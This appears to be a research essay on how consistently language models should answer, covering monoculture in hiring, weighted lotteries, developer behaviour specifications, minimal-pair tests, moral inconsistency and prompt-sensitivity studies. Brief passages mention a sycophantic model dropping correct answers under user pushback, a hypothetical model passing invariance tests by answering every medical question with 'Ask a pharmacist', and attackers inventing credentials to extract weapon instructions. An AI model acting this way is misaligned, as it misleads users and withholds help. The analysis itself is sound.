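Sameness can do more direct harm when models help to decide who gets a job or a loan. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would otherwise have used. When firms judge applicants separately, one may hire a good candidate whom another has overlooked, but firms that share an algorithm all overlook the same person.

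In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues use the term outcome homogenisation for cases in which the same people get bad results from many decision-makers. They measure it by the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects.

Suppose ten employers each interview 250 of the same 1,000 applicants. If they all use one model's ranking, the top 250 applicants get ten interviews each and the other 750 get none. An applicant ranked 300th is close to the cut-off, but applying to more of these employers will not help her. If each employer instead gave her an independent 25% chance, her chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75^10, or about 6%. Real employers would agree about some applicants even without a shared model, so the actual difference would be smaller.

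*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion, that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But the overall result can be good even when the same people lose every time. The ten employers hold 2,500 interviews whether 750 applicants get no interview or only a few do.

### Lotteries for scarce places

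Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that institutions should sometimes use chance deliberately. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a person's entitlement, in fairness, to be considered for a good. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance, even though their claims are almost equal. Broome's solution is a weighted lottery, which gives everyone with a claim some chance and people with stronger claims better odds.

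Jain and colleagues also argue from the uncertainty in a model's scores. The difference between the 250th and 300th applicants may be smaller than the error in measuring it. An employer that always follows the ranking treats this difference as real, and if a score is wrong, the error hurts the same applicant every time.

One objection to a lottery is that it sometimes gives a place to the wrong person. The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose view Jain and colleagues discuss, thinks it would be very unfair if someone with a very weak claim won a lottery against someone with a very strong one. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery that gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among people near the cut-off. In the hiring example, each employer could interview the top 125 applicants and choose another 125 by lottery from the next 250. The table gives approximate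 results, assuming for simplicity that everyone in a lottery has the same odds.

| How the ten employers choose | Chance that the 300th-ranked applicant gets no interview | Applicants out of 1,000 with no interview |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking | 100% | 750 |
| One lottery among everyone, with all ten using the result | 75% | 750 |
| Separate lotteries among everyone | 6% | 56 |
| Separate partial lotteries | 0.1% | 625 |

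Randomness does not reduce the number of people shut out if all the employers use the same draw. The partial lottery almost guarantees an interview for the applicant near the cut-off, but does not help the bottom 625. The separate lotteries among everyone help far more people, but equal odds do not reflect the strength of people's claims, so these lotteries would not satisfy Broome.

In simulations by Jain and colleagues, accepting a 2% loss in expected utility cut the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. Expected utility here means the share of places that went to people who would turn out to be good choices. They also tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. The lottery reduced selection accuracy by only 0.8%.

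An institution that uses a lottery still has to justify it publicly. Rejected applicants can reasonably ask why chance played a part and who set the odds. In response, an employer could publish its rules and show that scores near the cut-off were too close to distinguish applicants reliably. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice, however, because a court must judge each defendant on the evidence, not in comparison with others.

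The argument also gives little support to letting a language model's decisions vary from one run to the next. Jain and colleagues reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery because bias can concentrate the bad results on disadvantaged groups. The same objection applies to a model that accepts an application on one run and rejects it on the next, since nobody has matched the odds of acceptance to the strength of each applicant's claim. A fair lottery needs consistent scores from the model and a separate random draw that outsiders can check.

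## The case for varying style while holding values steady

Most of the arguments on both sides are compatible, because the case for consistency mostly concerns decisions and the case for variety mostly concerns ideas. A model could write a different story every time and still refuse the same dangerous requests. People who accept both cases think the right amount of variation depends on what the user has asked for. They want a model's style and ideas to vary while its values stay the same, which requires some way to distinguish its values from its style and ideas.

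### Four aims

Dhingra argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the aim, and sorts the common aims into four groups. The framework's title uses "madness" and "sin" for failures and "magic" and "heaven" for successes.

| Aim | Label | Favours | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Madness | Sameness | The model invents facts or contradicts itself |
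| Usefulness and novelty | Magic | Variety | The model's ideas become predictable |
| Fair representation | Sin | Variety | Some groups disappear or appear only as stereotypes |
| Safety | Heaven | Sameness | The model refuses one wording and answers another |

These preferences apply to particular features of an answer. Two programs with no lines of code in common can be equally good if they produce the same correct output. Recommendations should differ between people but fit each person's tastes, with enough surprises to keep the range from narrowing. Even a factual question may need more than one answer. Dhingra gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", where both Joe Biden and Donald Trump are correct because the office changed hands on 20 January. A model that always replied "Donald Trump" would be consistent but would leave out Biden.

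One request can involve several aims. Dhingra gives the example "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" To be accurate, the model must keep to established medical facts, including how drugs interact. To be safe, it must always avoid dangerous doses and unverified treatments. To be useful, it should offer a wide range of options, such as medicines and therapy.

Suppose 20 people send this question. Every reply that gives a daily limit for paracetamol should give the same one, usually 4 grams for a healthy adult, and every reply that mentions opioids should warn against drinking alcohol with them. The treatment options might include exercise, physiotherapy, psychological therapy, medicines for nerve pain and referral to a pain clinic. As with contested questions, covering all the options in every reply serves a patient better than recommending one at random.

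If each of the 20 replies covers the full range, their content can be nearly identical. The aims of breadth and consistency therefore conflict less on this question than they first appear to.

However, the safe dose varies between patients. A patient who adds that she has liver disease may need a lower limit, and repeating the usual 4 grams to her would be consistent but dangerous. The model should consistently apply the same rule for determining the dose from a patient's circumstances.

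### Conflicts between the aims

Dhingra compares all six pairs of aims and finds tension in five. In medicine, accuracy can conflict with fair representation. A patient's age and race can be clinically relevant, so leaving them out may avoid stereotypes but make the diagnosis worse. Training for factual consistency can also suppress cultural differences that a good answer should reflect.

Accuracy can also conflict with usefulness. A sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. Conversely, methods that make a model more factual by suppressing uncertainty can make its creative writing less expressive.

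Safety conflicts with both aims that favour variety. Many researchers blame safety-driven training for making creative output so similar. Such training may also narrow the range of people and cultures that a model represents. Dhingra cites work showing that reward models, which rate replies during training, give lower scores to African American English.

Usefulness and fair representation both favour varied answers, but they favour different kinds of variety. A model that tailors its recommendations to a user's identity may serve some users well and still reinforce stereotypes about their group. Of the four aims, only safety and accuracy favour the same behaviour. Dhingra thinks this helps explain why standard training puts usefulness and fair representation at a disadvantage.

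Several of these conflicts are side effects of training rather than contradictions in what people want. A story can have an original plot and still leave out instructions for making a bomb. If training a model to refuse makes its plots duller, a better training method could in principle fix that. The conflict over age and race in diagnosis is harder to remove, because someone has to judge in each case whether those facts matter. Dhingra acknowledges that the framework identifies conflicts without resolving them. Developers have to resolve them, and two of the largest have published documents describing how they want their models to behave.

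### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models compares Claude to a good actor. Claude may change its tone or adopt a persona to suit the setting or a legitimate request, but its underlying values and personality should stay the same. A novelist can therefore ask for a murderer's monologue without making Claude more willing to help with a murder. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse.

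The constitution gives a further reason for steady decisions. Claude usually can't verify who sent a message, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send it in that context and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some requests could lead to such great harm that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would cause it. Claude can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

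A simple calculation shows what this implies for consistency. Suppose that a share q of the senders would misuse the answer, that each misuse does harm h, and that every other sender gains a benefit b. If the model answers with probability r, the expected value per sender is

V = r[(1 − q)b − qh]

If one sender in 1,000 is a misuser, answering is worthwhile as long as the harm from each misuse is less than 999 times the benefit to each honest sender. Since V is proportional to r, the best policy is to always answer if the bracket is positive and never answer if it is negative. Answering half the time is never better than the better of these two policies, and it is worse in practice if people who were refused can ask again.

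Under this calculation, a small edit to a prompt should affect the decision only if it changes q, h or b enough to matter. Adding a comma reveals almost nothing about the sender. But the constitution treats a question about how to whittle a knife differently when the user adds that the knife is for killing a relative. It also gives Claude more latitude on questions about maximum doses of medicines when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, although Claude should remember that people can pretend to be doctors.

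Near the point where V is zero, a tiny change in the estimated share of misusers can switch this policy from always answering to always refusing. That violates Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition that similar cases must have similar chances. The expected loss from either decision is small at that point, so a flip there matters less than a flip on a clearly harmless or clearly dangerous request. But a model can only guess at q, and a request that appears borderline may be far from borderline.

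The constitution also points out that all copies of a given Claude model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. This correlation is a good reason to want variety in ideas but a weaker reason to want it in decisions, because random variation that stops some copies from repeating a wrong decision would also turn some right decisions into wrong ones.

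Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgement, and keeps firm rules for a few cases with very high stakes. It accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. Judgement lets a model respond to details that no rule anticipated, but it also makes irrelevant details more likely to influence the decision.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on written rules. On 29 October 2026, it released the current version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions essentially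 unchanged.

That ranking determines how easily each kind of behaviour can change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, sets out five levels of authority:

- Root rules are fixed, and neither users nor developers can override them.
- System rules come only from OpenAI and can vary with the product or the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from the companies that build on the model.
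- User-level defaults, such as objectivity, change only if someone explicitly asks.
- Guidelines, such as those on tone, can change in response to hints from the context.

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that overriding truthfulness or objectivity takes an explicit instruction because they are meant to be anchors for trust that don't "quietly drift based on vibes". An explicit request makes any change visible.

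A model should grant requests to change its style much more readily than requests to change its substance. Suppose a user writes in cheerful slang, mentions that she supports higher taxes, and asks what economists think of them. The reply can be chattier to match her tone, but it should not be more favourable to higher taxes unless she asks for the case for them. If she then asks how to build a bomb, the model should refuse regardless of her tone or any explicit instruction.

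The October update took this separation further. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style could adapt to people's preferences, but kept the default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

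OpenAI gave up some predictability by retiring these rules. In the earlier version, it had defended defaults partly because a model that works everything out afresh is harder to predict. For instance, a default settles whether the model adds an explanation when someone asks for code. OpenAI also argues that specific guidance replaces many separate judgements and so "reduces variation across similar prompts". With fewer rules on style, two people may now get replies to the same question that look quite different. That is acceptable if their preferences differ, but less so if the model has read too much into their wording.

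The boundary between style and values is also disputable. Mowshowitz objects that the update removed whole sections titled "love humanity" and "be curious" as if they were style guidance, when in his view loving humanity is not a matter of style. The objection has some force, because a model that cares less about a user's welfare may give different advice as well as use a cooler tone.

Style can also affect substance in more ordinary ways. "Your plan has a fatal flaw" and "You might want to look at the budget again" could come from the same assessment, but a reader of the gentler version may go ahead with the plan. OpenAI's rules partly address this by requiring the model to be warm and polite but not tell white lies, even where OpenAI recognises that warmth and honesty conflict. A good test of whether a change is only stylistic is whether readers of both versions would believe the same things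 and know the same risks.

The Spec's rules on refusal also don't apply identically to everyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, under which the model refuses violent or sexualised role-play that immerses the user in the scene. An adult and a teenager can therefore send the same words and properly get different answers, because the same rule takes age into account. If a model had to guess a user's age from spelling and slang, it would apply the rule less consistently, since a small prompt change could move an adult into the stricter category.

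Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, which is not evidence of how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and may teach models something other than what was intended.

### Edits that should change the answer

If steadiness means applying the same rule, a test of steadiness has to include cases where the rule requires a different answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method of testing language systems that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance tests make edits that should leave the answer unchanged. For example, replacing one city with another in a message to an airline should not affect whether a system classifies the message as positive or negative. Its directional tests make edits that should push the answer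 a particular way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame" to the message, for instance, should not make its classification more positive.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to existing test questions, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. On ten datasets, the models of the time did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25%. The models had apparently learned shortcuts that worked on the original questions without tracking the details that made the answers correct. Current models are far more capable, so the 25% figure is out of date, but the method still applies.

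A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one small way. In the first three pairs below, the one-word change is a real reason to answer differently.

| Original prompt | Edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Can my daughter eat grapes? | "daughter" becomes "dog" | Yes, because grapes can poison dogs |
| Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol? | "paracetamol" becomes "warfarin" | Yes, because ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of serious bleeding |
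| Should I tell my friend I dislike her wedding dress before the wedding? | "before" becomes "after" | Probably, because she can no longer choose another dress |
| Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol? | "Can I" becomes "May I" | No, because the question is the same |

The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Changing "daughter" to "dog" in the question about grapes replaces one word but changes the correct answer, while a paraphrase might replace every word and require the same answer.

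A model can pass every invariance test by ignoring what the user wrote. If it answers every medical question with "Ask a pharmacist", its flip rate is zero. A model that changes its answer after every edit would respond to all the edits that matter but fail every invariance test. If a test averaged the results over equal numbers of edits that should and shouldn't change the answer, both models could score 50%. The two kinds of edit therefore need separate scores, and a model needs to do well on both. Riasat's gene-ranking test, in which Claude returned the same list under two different instructions, shows why it is necessary to score the edits that should change the answer.

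No fixed list of harmless edits will work for every question. Changing a person's age from 30 to 80 should often change advice about a medicine, but not whether the model explains it respectfully. The dialect a user writes in may be relevant if she asks for help with her accent, but not if she asks for help with her tax return. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which edits matter for each question. People may disagree about the answer, which is manageable for a question about grapes and warfarin but much harder for moral questions.

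### When moral inconsistency is reasonable

Many researchers assume that a model should be morally consistent. The benchmark *SaGE* (2024), for example, treats different answers to equivalent moral questions as a failure. It found such inconsistency in the leading models of its time, and found no direct relationship between consistency and accuracy.

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified and desirable under each. They still regard consistency as good, but as a norm that a strong enough reason can override. A model may depart from it if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify doing so and the model makes those reasons transparent. They consider benchmarks that treat consistency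 as an unqualified good misguided and possibly counterproductive.

Many everyday moral situations show that people are not at fault merely because their verdict changes from one case to another. Someone who values honesty may still lie to a violent man who asks where his wife is hiding. A doctor should stop recommending a treatment when she learns that it harms patients, even though she will then have given different advice to similar people. A guest may praise a bad meal at one table and criticise a bad meal at another because the second host is a chef who asked for criticism.

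A deeper version of the objection is that morality may not form a consistent system at all. Queloz (2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things are connected in a relatively simple web while lies are not. If so, a model could move towards the truth even from partly inconsistent training data. Queloz doubts that this fully applies to values. Loyalty and fairness, for example, may both matter without any formula that ranks them in every case. A model trained to remove every tension between its answers might then become more consistent by neglecting one of the two.

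A justified departure can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary contradiction. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) looks for contradictions by translating a model's answers into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. In one example, a model asked about dividing resources among branches treated equal distribution as a strict obligation. In another reply, after the prompt had changed the costs and benefits, it accepted that favouring the busiest branches might be justified.

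The change followed new information, so it could be reasonable by the standard of Stenseke and colleagues. The problem may lie in the earlier reply, because if equal distribution is obligatory whatever the consequences, new consequences can't make an exception permissible. If the model had called equal distribution a strong presumption, the two replies would be consistent. The contradiction is also less strict than it looks, since in the later reply, as translated, the model concedes only that favouring busy branches could compromise equal access. A test that only counted changed verdicts would not show whether the change was reasonable, which reply was at fault, or how strict the contradiction was.

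The objection does little to weaken the requirement that a model's decisions stay the same when edits to a prompt don't change its meaning. A synonym or a typing error adds no moral or contextual reason to decide differently, so it can't justify a departure even under the defeasible norm. The most likely exception is a real dilemma, where two options are equally defensible and a model might pick either one. But the user would learn more from a reply that explained the dilemma, and the model could give that explanation every time.

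The objection is stronger against the idea that developers can check a model's values by looking for identical verdicts. A model with steady values will give different verdicts whenever the relevant facts differ, and people will disagree about which facts are relevant. A more demanding version of the view still holds, in which the model must respond to the same reasons in the same way. This version is harder to test because researchers must examine why an answer changed as well as whether it did.

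A tester can check a model's stated reason for changing its answer by altering the fact that the reason depends on. Asking the model for its reasons is not enough, since a fluent model can plausibly justify almost any change. If a model advises silence after the wedding because the friend can no longer change her dress, the tester can add that she plans to wear it again at a second ceremony next month. The advice should move back towards honesty. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably didn't determine the answer, or the model left out another reason.

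If a model sets aside a norm when given a good reason, attackers have an incentive to invent one. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a safety inspector, and the model can rarely check. This is a strong argument for keeping a small number of rules that no context overrides, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do. Such rules will occasionally produce the wrong answer for an honest person with an unusual need. Those errors are worth accepting when the possible harm is catastrophic, but the same reasoning doesn't justify inflexible rules for a question about a wedding dress.

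## How much rewording a question changes the answer

Almost everyone agrees that rewording a question with a right answer should not change a model's reply, but researchers disagree about how often it does. Early studies reported very large effects, but some of these came from how the researchers marked the answers.

### Large swings and rigid marking

*Same Question, Different Answers* cites a 2023 study in which Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts changed models' accuracy enough to reorder their rankings. If these effects are real, a benchmark score depends on the tester's phrasing as well as on the model.

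In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that models often gave correct answers in a form the marking software didn't recognise. They tested seven models on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each benchmark had 12 templates, which kept the question but changed the instructions around it and, on multiple-choice tests, the labels on the options. One template asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", while another numbered the options and ended with "Response:".

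A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives each option, without reading a reply. This can fail if the prompt template leads the model to start with other words. A model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" gives most of its probability to "I", so the small probabilities left for A, B, C and D may reveal little about its choice. For open-ended questions, some software counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

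Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked whether each reply matched the known answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005 and the average was 90%. The probability method was probably at fault, because guessing among four options would score 25%, and a model that can answer most of the questions under one template is unlikely to do no better than guessing under another.

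Model rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models, so the choice of template could still change which model came out ahead.

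The improvement also appeared in Llama 2, an earlier model released in 2023, whose standard deviation was 0.14 under the older marking and 0.02 with the judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that replacing rigid marking with a judge leaves open whether the judge is itself sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses under two differently worded sets of instructions. The preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases. However, choosing between two plausible responses is much harder than checking a reply against a known answer. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge instead, the average scores barely changed. The main difference was that the standard deviation of Gemini's scores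 was 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

### What a steady average can hide

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark one model's replies to 50 questions, each written in all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Model checked | Questions that were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
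| ARC-Challenge | School science | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Very difficult science | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Questions about stories | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

Overall, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues see this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But on the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, its correctness varied on almost half of the questions.

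Some of these changes had causes other than wording, such as the different worked examples in the MATH templates. But the table can also miss changes, because it counts 12 different wrong answers to a question as agreement. This matters most for SimpleQA, because GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 16% of its questions correctly in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Much of the 88% probably consists of questions it got wrong every time.

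Because gains and losses cancel, a steady average can hide many changed answers. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions. Whatever the wording, a model gets 720 of them right and 80 wrong. It gets each of the remaining 200 right under 90% of wordings, so its average score is 90%. If the wording affects each question independently, the standard deviation of the score is

√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.004

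Over 12 wordings, however, the model would get about 144 questions, or 14% of the test, right at least once and wrong at least once. These figures are close to Gemma 2's on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was 0.005 and 14% of the checked questions changed. Hua and colleagues' main result is therefore compatible with considerable instability in individual answers. The average may be enough for comparing models, but someone asking a single question is affected if the answer depends on how they word it.

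*Brittlebench* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let D be the question, P the wording and R the run. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E_D,P[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The first term is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, the second is the variance from wording, and the third is the variance between repeat runs. In the example above, with no variation between runs, wording contributes 0.018 of the total variance of 0.09, or 20% of the variation in correctness, although it moves the average by less than half a point. *Brittlebench* uses only one run for each wording, so its estimate for wording includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit.

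### Rewording the question itself

Hua and colleagues did not reword the questions, so their results offer little evidence about what happens when users ask the same thing in their own words. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* kept the instructions fixed and reworded the questions, using paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. It tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and found that, on average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions across the different wordings.

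The rankings hardly changed, but most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse. Scores may have dropped because the models had seen the original questions in training. Drops tended to be more common on older benchmarks, which are more likely to appear in training data, but this trend was not statistically significant.

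The 15% to 30% range may not apply to strong models. The 34 models included several that did no better than guessing, and the only closed model was GPT-4o mini. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally, but in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, the model has to choose how an unfinished passage continues.

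*Same Question, Different Answers* checked its paraphrases more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and the researchers discarded any that were too close to the original wording. They then kept a paraphrase only if a judge model confirmed that it asked for the same information and a separate model found that it and the original implied each other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them matched, depending on the benchmark.

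The study tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using greedy decoding. GPT-4.1 shows most clearly that average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. On SimpleQA, it got 38.3% of the original questions right, and 38.4% when the researchers used its most common result across all wordings of each question. Yet for 13.9% of questions, the most common result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the result for the original wording, and for 29.7%, the result varied across wordings. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, these figures were only 4.9% and 7.7%.

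Bad paraphrases could distort the 29.7% figure more easily than the 13.9% figure. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase, though that paraphrase wouldn't always change the result. One bad paraphrase is much less likely to change the most common category, so the 13.9% figure is more reliable. The researchers report that stricter checks on the paraphrases did not change their conclusions. Some of the changes were from an incorrect answer to no answer, which is less serious than losing a correct answer.

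Models also often got a question wrong in its original wording but right in at least one rewording. The researchers take this to mean that the model has the knowledge but does not reliably retrieve it. That is probably part of the explanation, but each rewording also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

Asking a model to write its own paraphrases before answering had mixed results. On part of SimpleQA, it raised GPT-4.1's share of correct answers from 39.4% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5's share rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of incorrect answers jumped from 39.5% to 68.2%, mostly because it guessed at questions it would otherwise have declined.

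### One character between examples

Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated these examples, trying 30 options that included commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators was 16 to 29 points for four open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was 2 to 10 points for the open models.

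The 46-point figure depends on an outlier. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark as the separator and 49% with a colon, but between 61% and 79% with each of the other 28 characters. The 18-point range among those 28 is still large for such a small edit.

Rigid scoring may account for part of this effect. Su and colleagues scored the open models from their output probabilities and GPT-4o with a text-matching rule, both methods of the kind Hua and colleagues criticise. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 42% and 48% on ARC-Challenge in Su and colleagues' tests, whereas it averaged 83% when Hua and colleagues had a judge read its replies. The two studies used different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that Su and colleagues' scoring missed many correct answers.

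Marking may not explain everything, however. Su and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B find an entry in a list and return the matching value. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of how strongly the model relied on the right entry was 25% higher with line breaks between entries than with spaces. The separator therefore seems to have affected both how well the model found the information and how it presented the answer.

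Telling Llama 3.1 70B which character separated the examples raised its average score on a test of common sense from 52% to 78%. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) likewise argues that vague prompts cause much of models' sensitivity to prompt changes when they sort texts into categories. It found that prompts with clear instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation than minimal ones. Users can often reduce the problem by making the task and layout explicit, and developers can train models to be less sensitive to wording.

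### Medical questions and newer models

In medicine, a changed answer could harm someone. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) concludes that models are too unpredictable for clinical use because minor changes in phrasing can alter their advice. The study tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 questions from a medical exam dataset. It then reworded the questions by replacing medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", or by restructuring the text. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with restructuring.

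These figures only weakly support such a strong conclusion. The share of valid responses doesn't show how often a diagnosis changed. The restructuring method could also replace terms with related ones, which may have altered the case. Alkaeed gives an example in which a model switched from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs after a rewording, but one example cannot show how common such errors are.

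*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about current frontier models. Register means the patient's manner of speaking. The models had to give the most likely diagnosis, up to three alternatives, the next steps in care and any warning signs that needed urgent attention. The researchers made 115,200 calls across eight models, and their main analysis covered five of them: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen4-Max.

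A model that gives the same diagnosis when a question is reworded may still change its treatment advice. Language style affected treatment advice in the MedPerturb tests of older models. A consistent diagnosis can also be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were independent in small models answering clinical questions.

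*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of 2025. They answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three sets of instructions: one was minimal, one gave the model an expert persona and a method to follow, and one demanded a single letter. No frontier model's accuracy changed by as much as one point. The other studies described here did not use current frontier models. Hua and colleagues and Su and colleagues mostly used small open models, and the strongest models in *Same Question, Different Answers* were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family.

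In this case the average does limit how many answers could have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, so its errors under all three sets add up to 4% of the questions. Even if every error was on a different question, no more than 4% of its answers could have switched. A score of 38%, like GPT-4.1's on SimpleQA, does not set such a tight limit. But Ku changed only the instructions, so the result does not show that these models would handle reworded questions equally well.

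Longer reasoning before an answer may also make answers steadier. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen 3 models gave steadier answers when they reasoned at length, and larger versions were steadier than smaller ones. The benefit may not extend to every model or task. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored recorded attempts to carry out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to the wording of the instruction but Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive.

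### How wording affects the calculation

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The layers after it turn its hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Liu and Chu treat these later layers as a mathematical function and approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which uses the function's slope to estimate how its output changes when its input changes slightly.

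Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts produce at the same layer, and let y be the token for the correct answer. Then

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The left side is the change in the log probability of the correct answer. On the right, the gradient ∇log p(y | h₀) describes how strongly that log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. The difference h₁ − h₀ is how far the rewording has moved the hidden state, and in which direction. Under this approximation, the change can be no larger than the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the hidden states:

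|change in log p(y)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

For example, if the gradient has a length of 0.01 and the distance is 70, the log probability can change by at most 0.7. The probability of the correct answer could then roughly double or halve.

Liu and Chu found that 11 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, moved prompts with the same meaning apart. This limit would be small if the models brought such prompts close together. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank through the layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. An image classifier they examined for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

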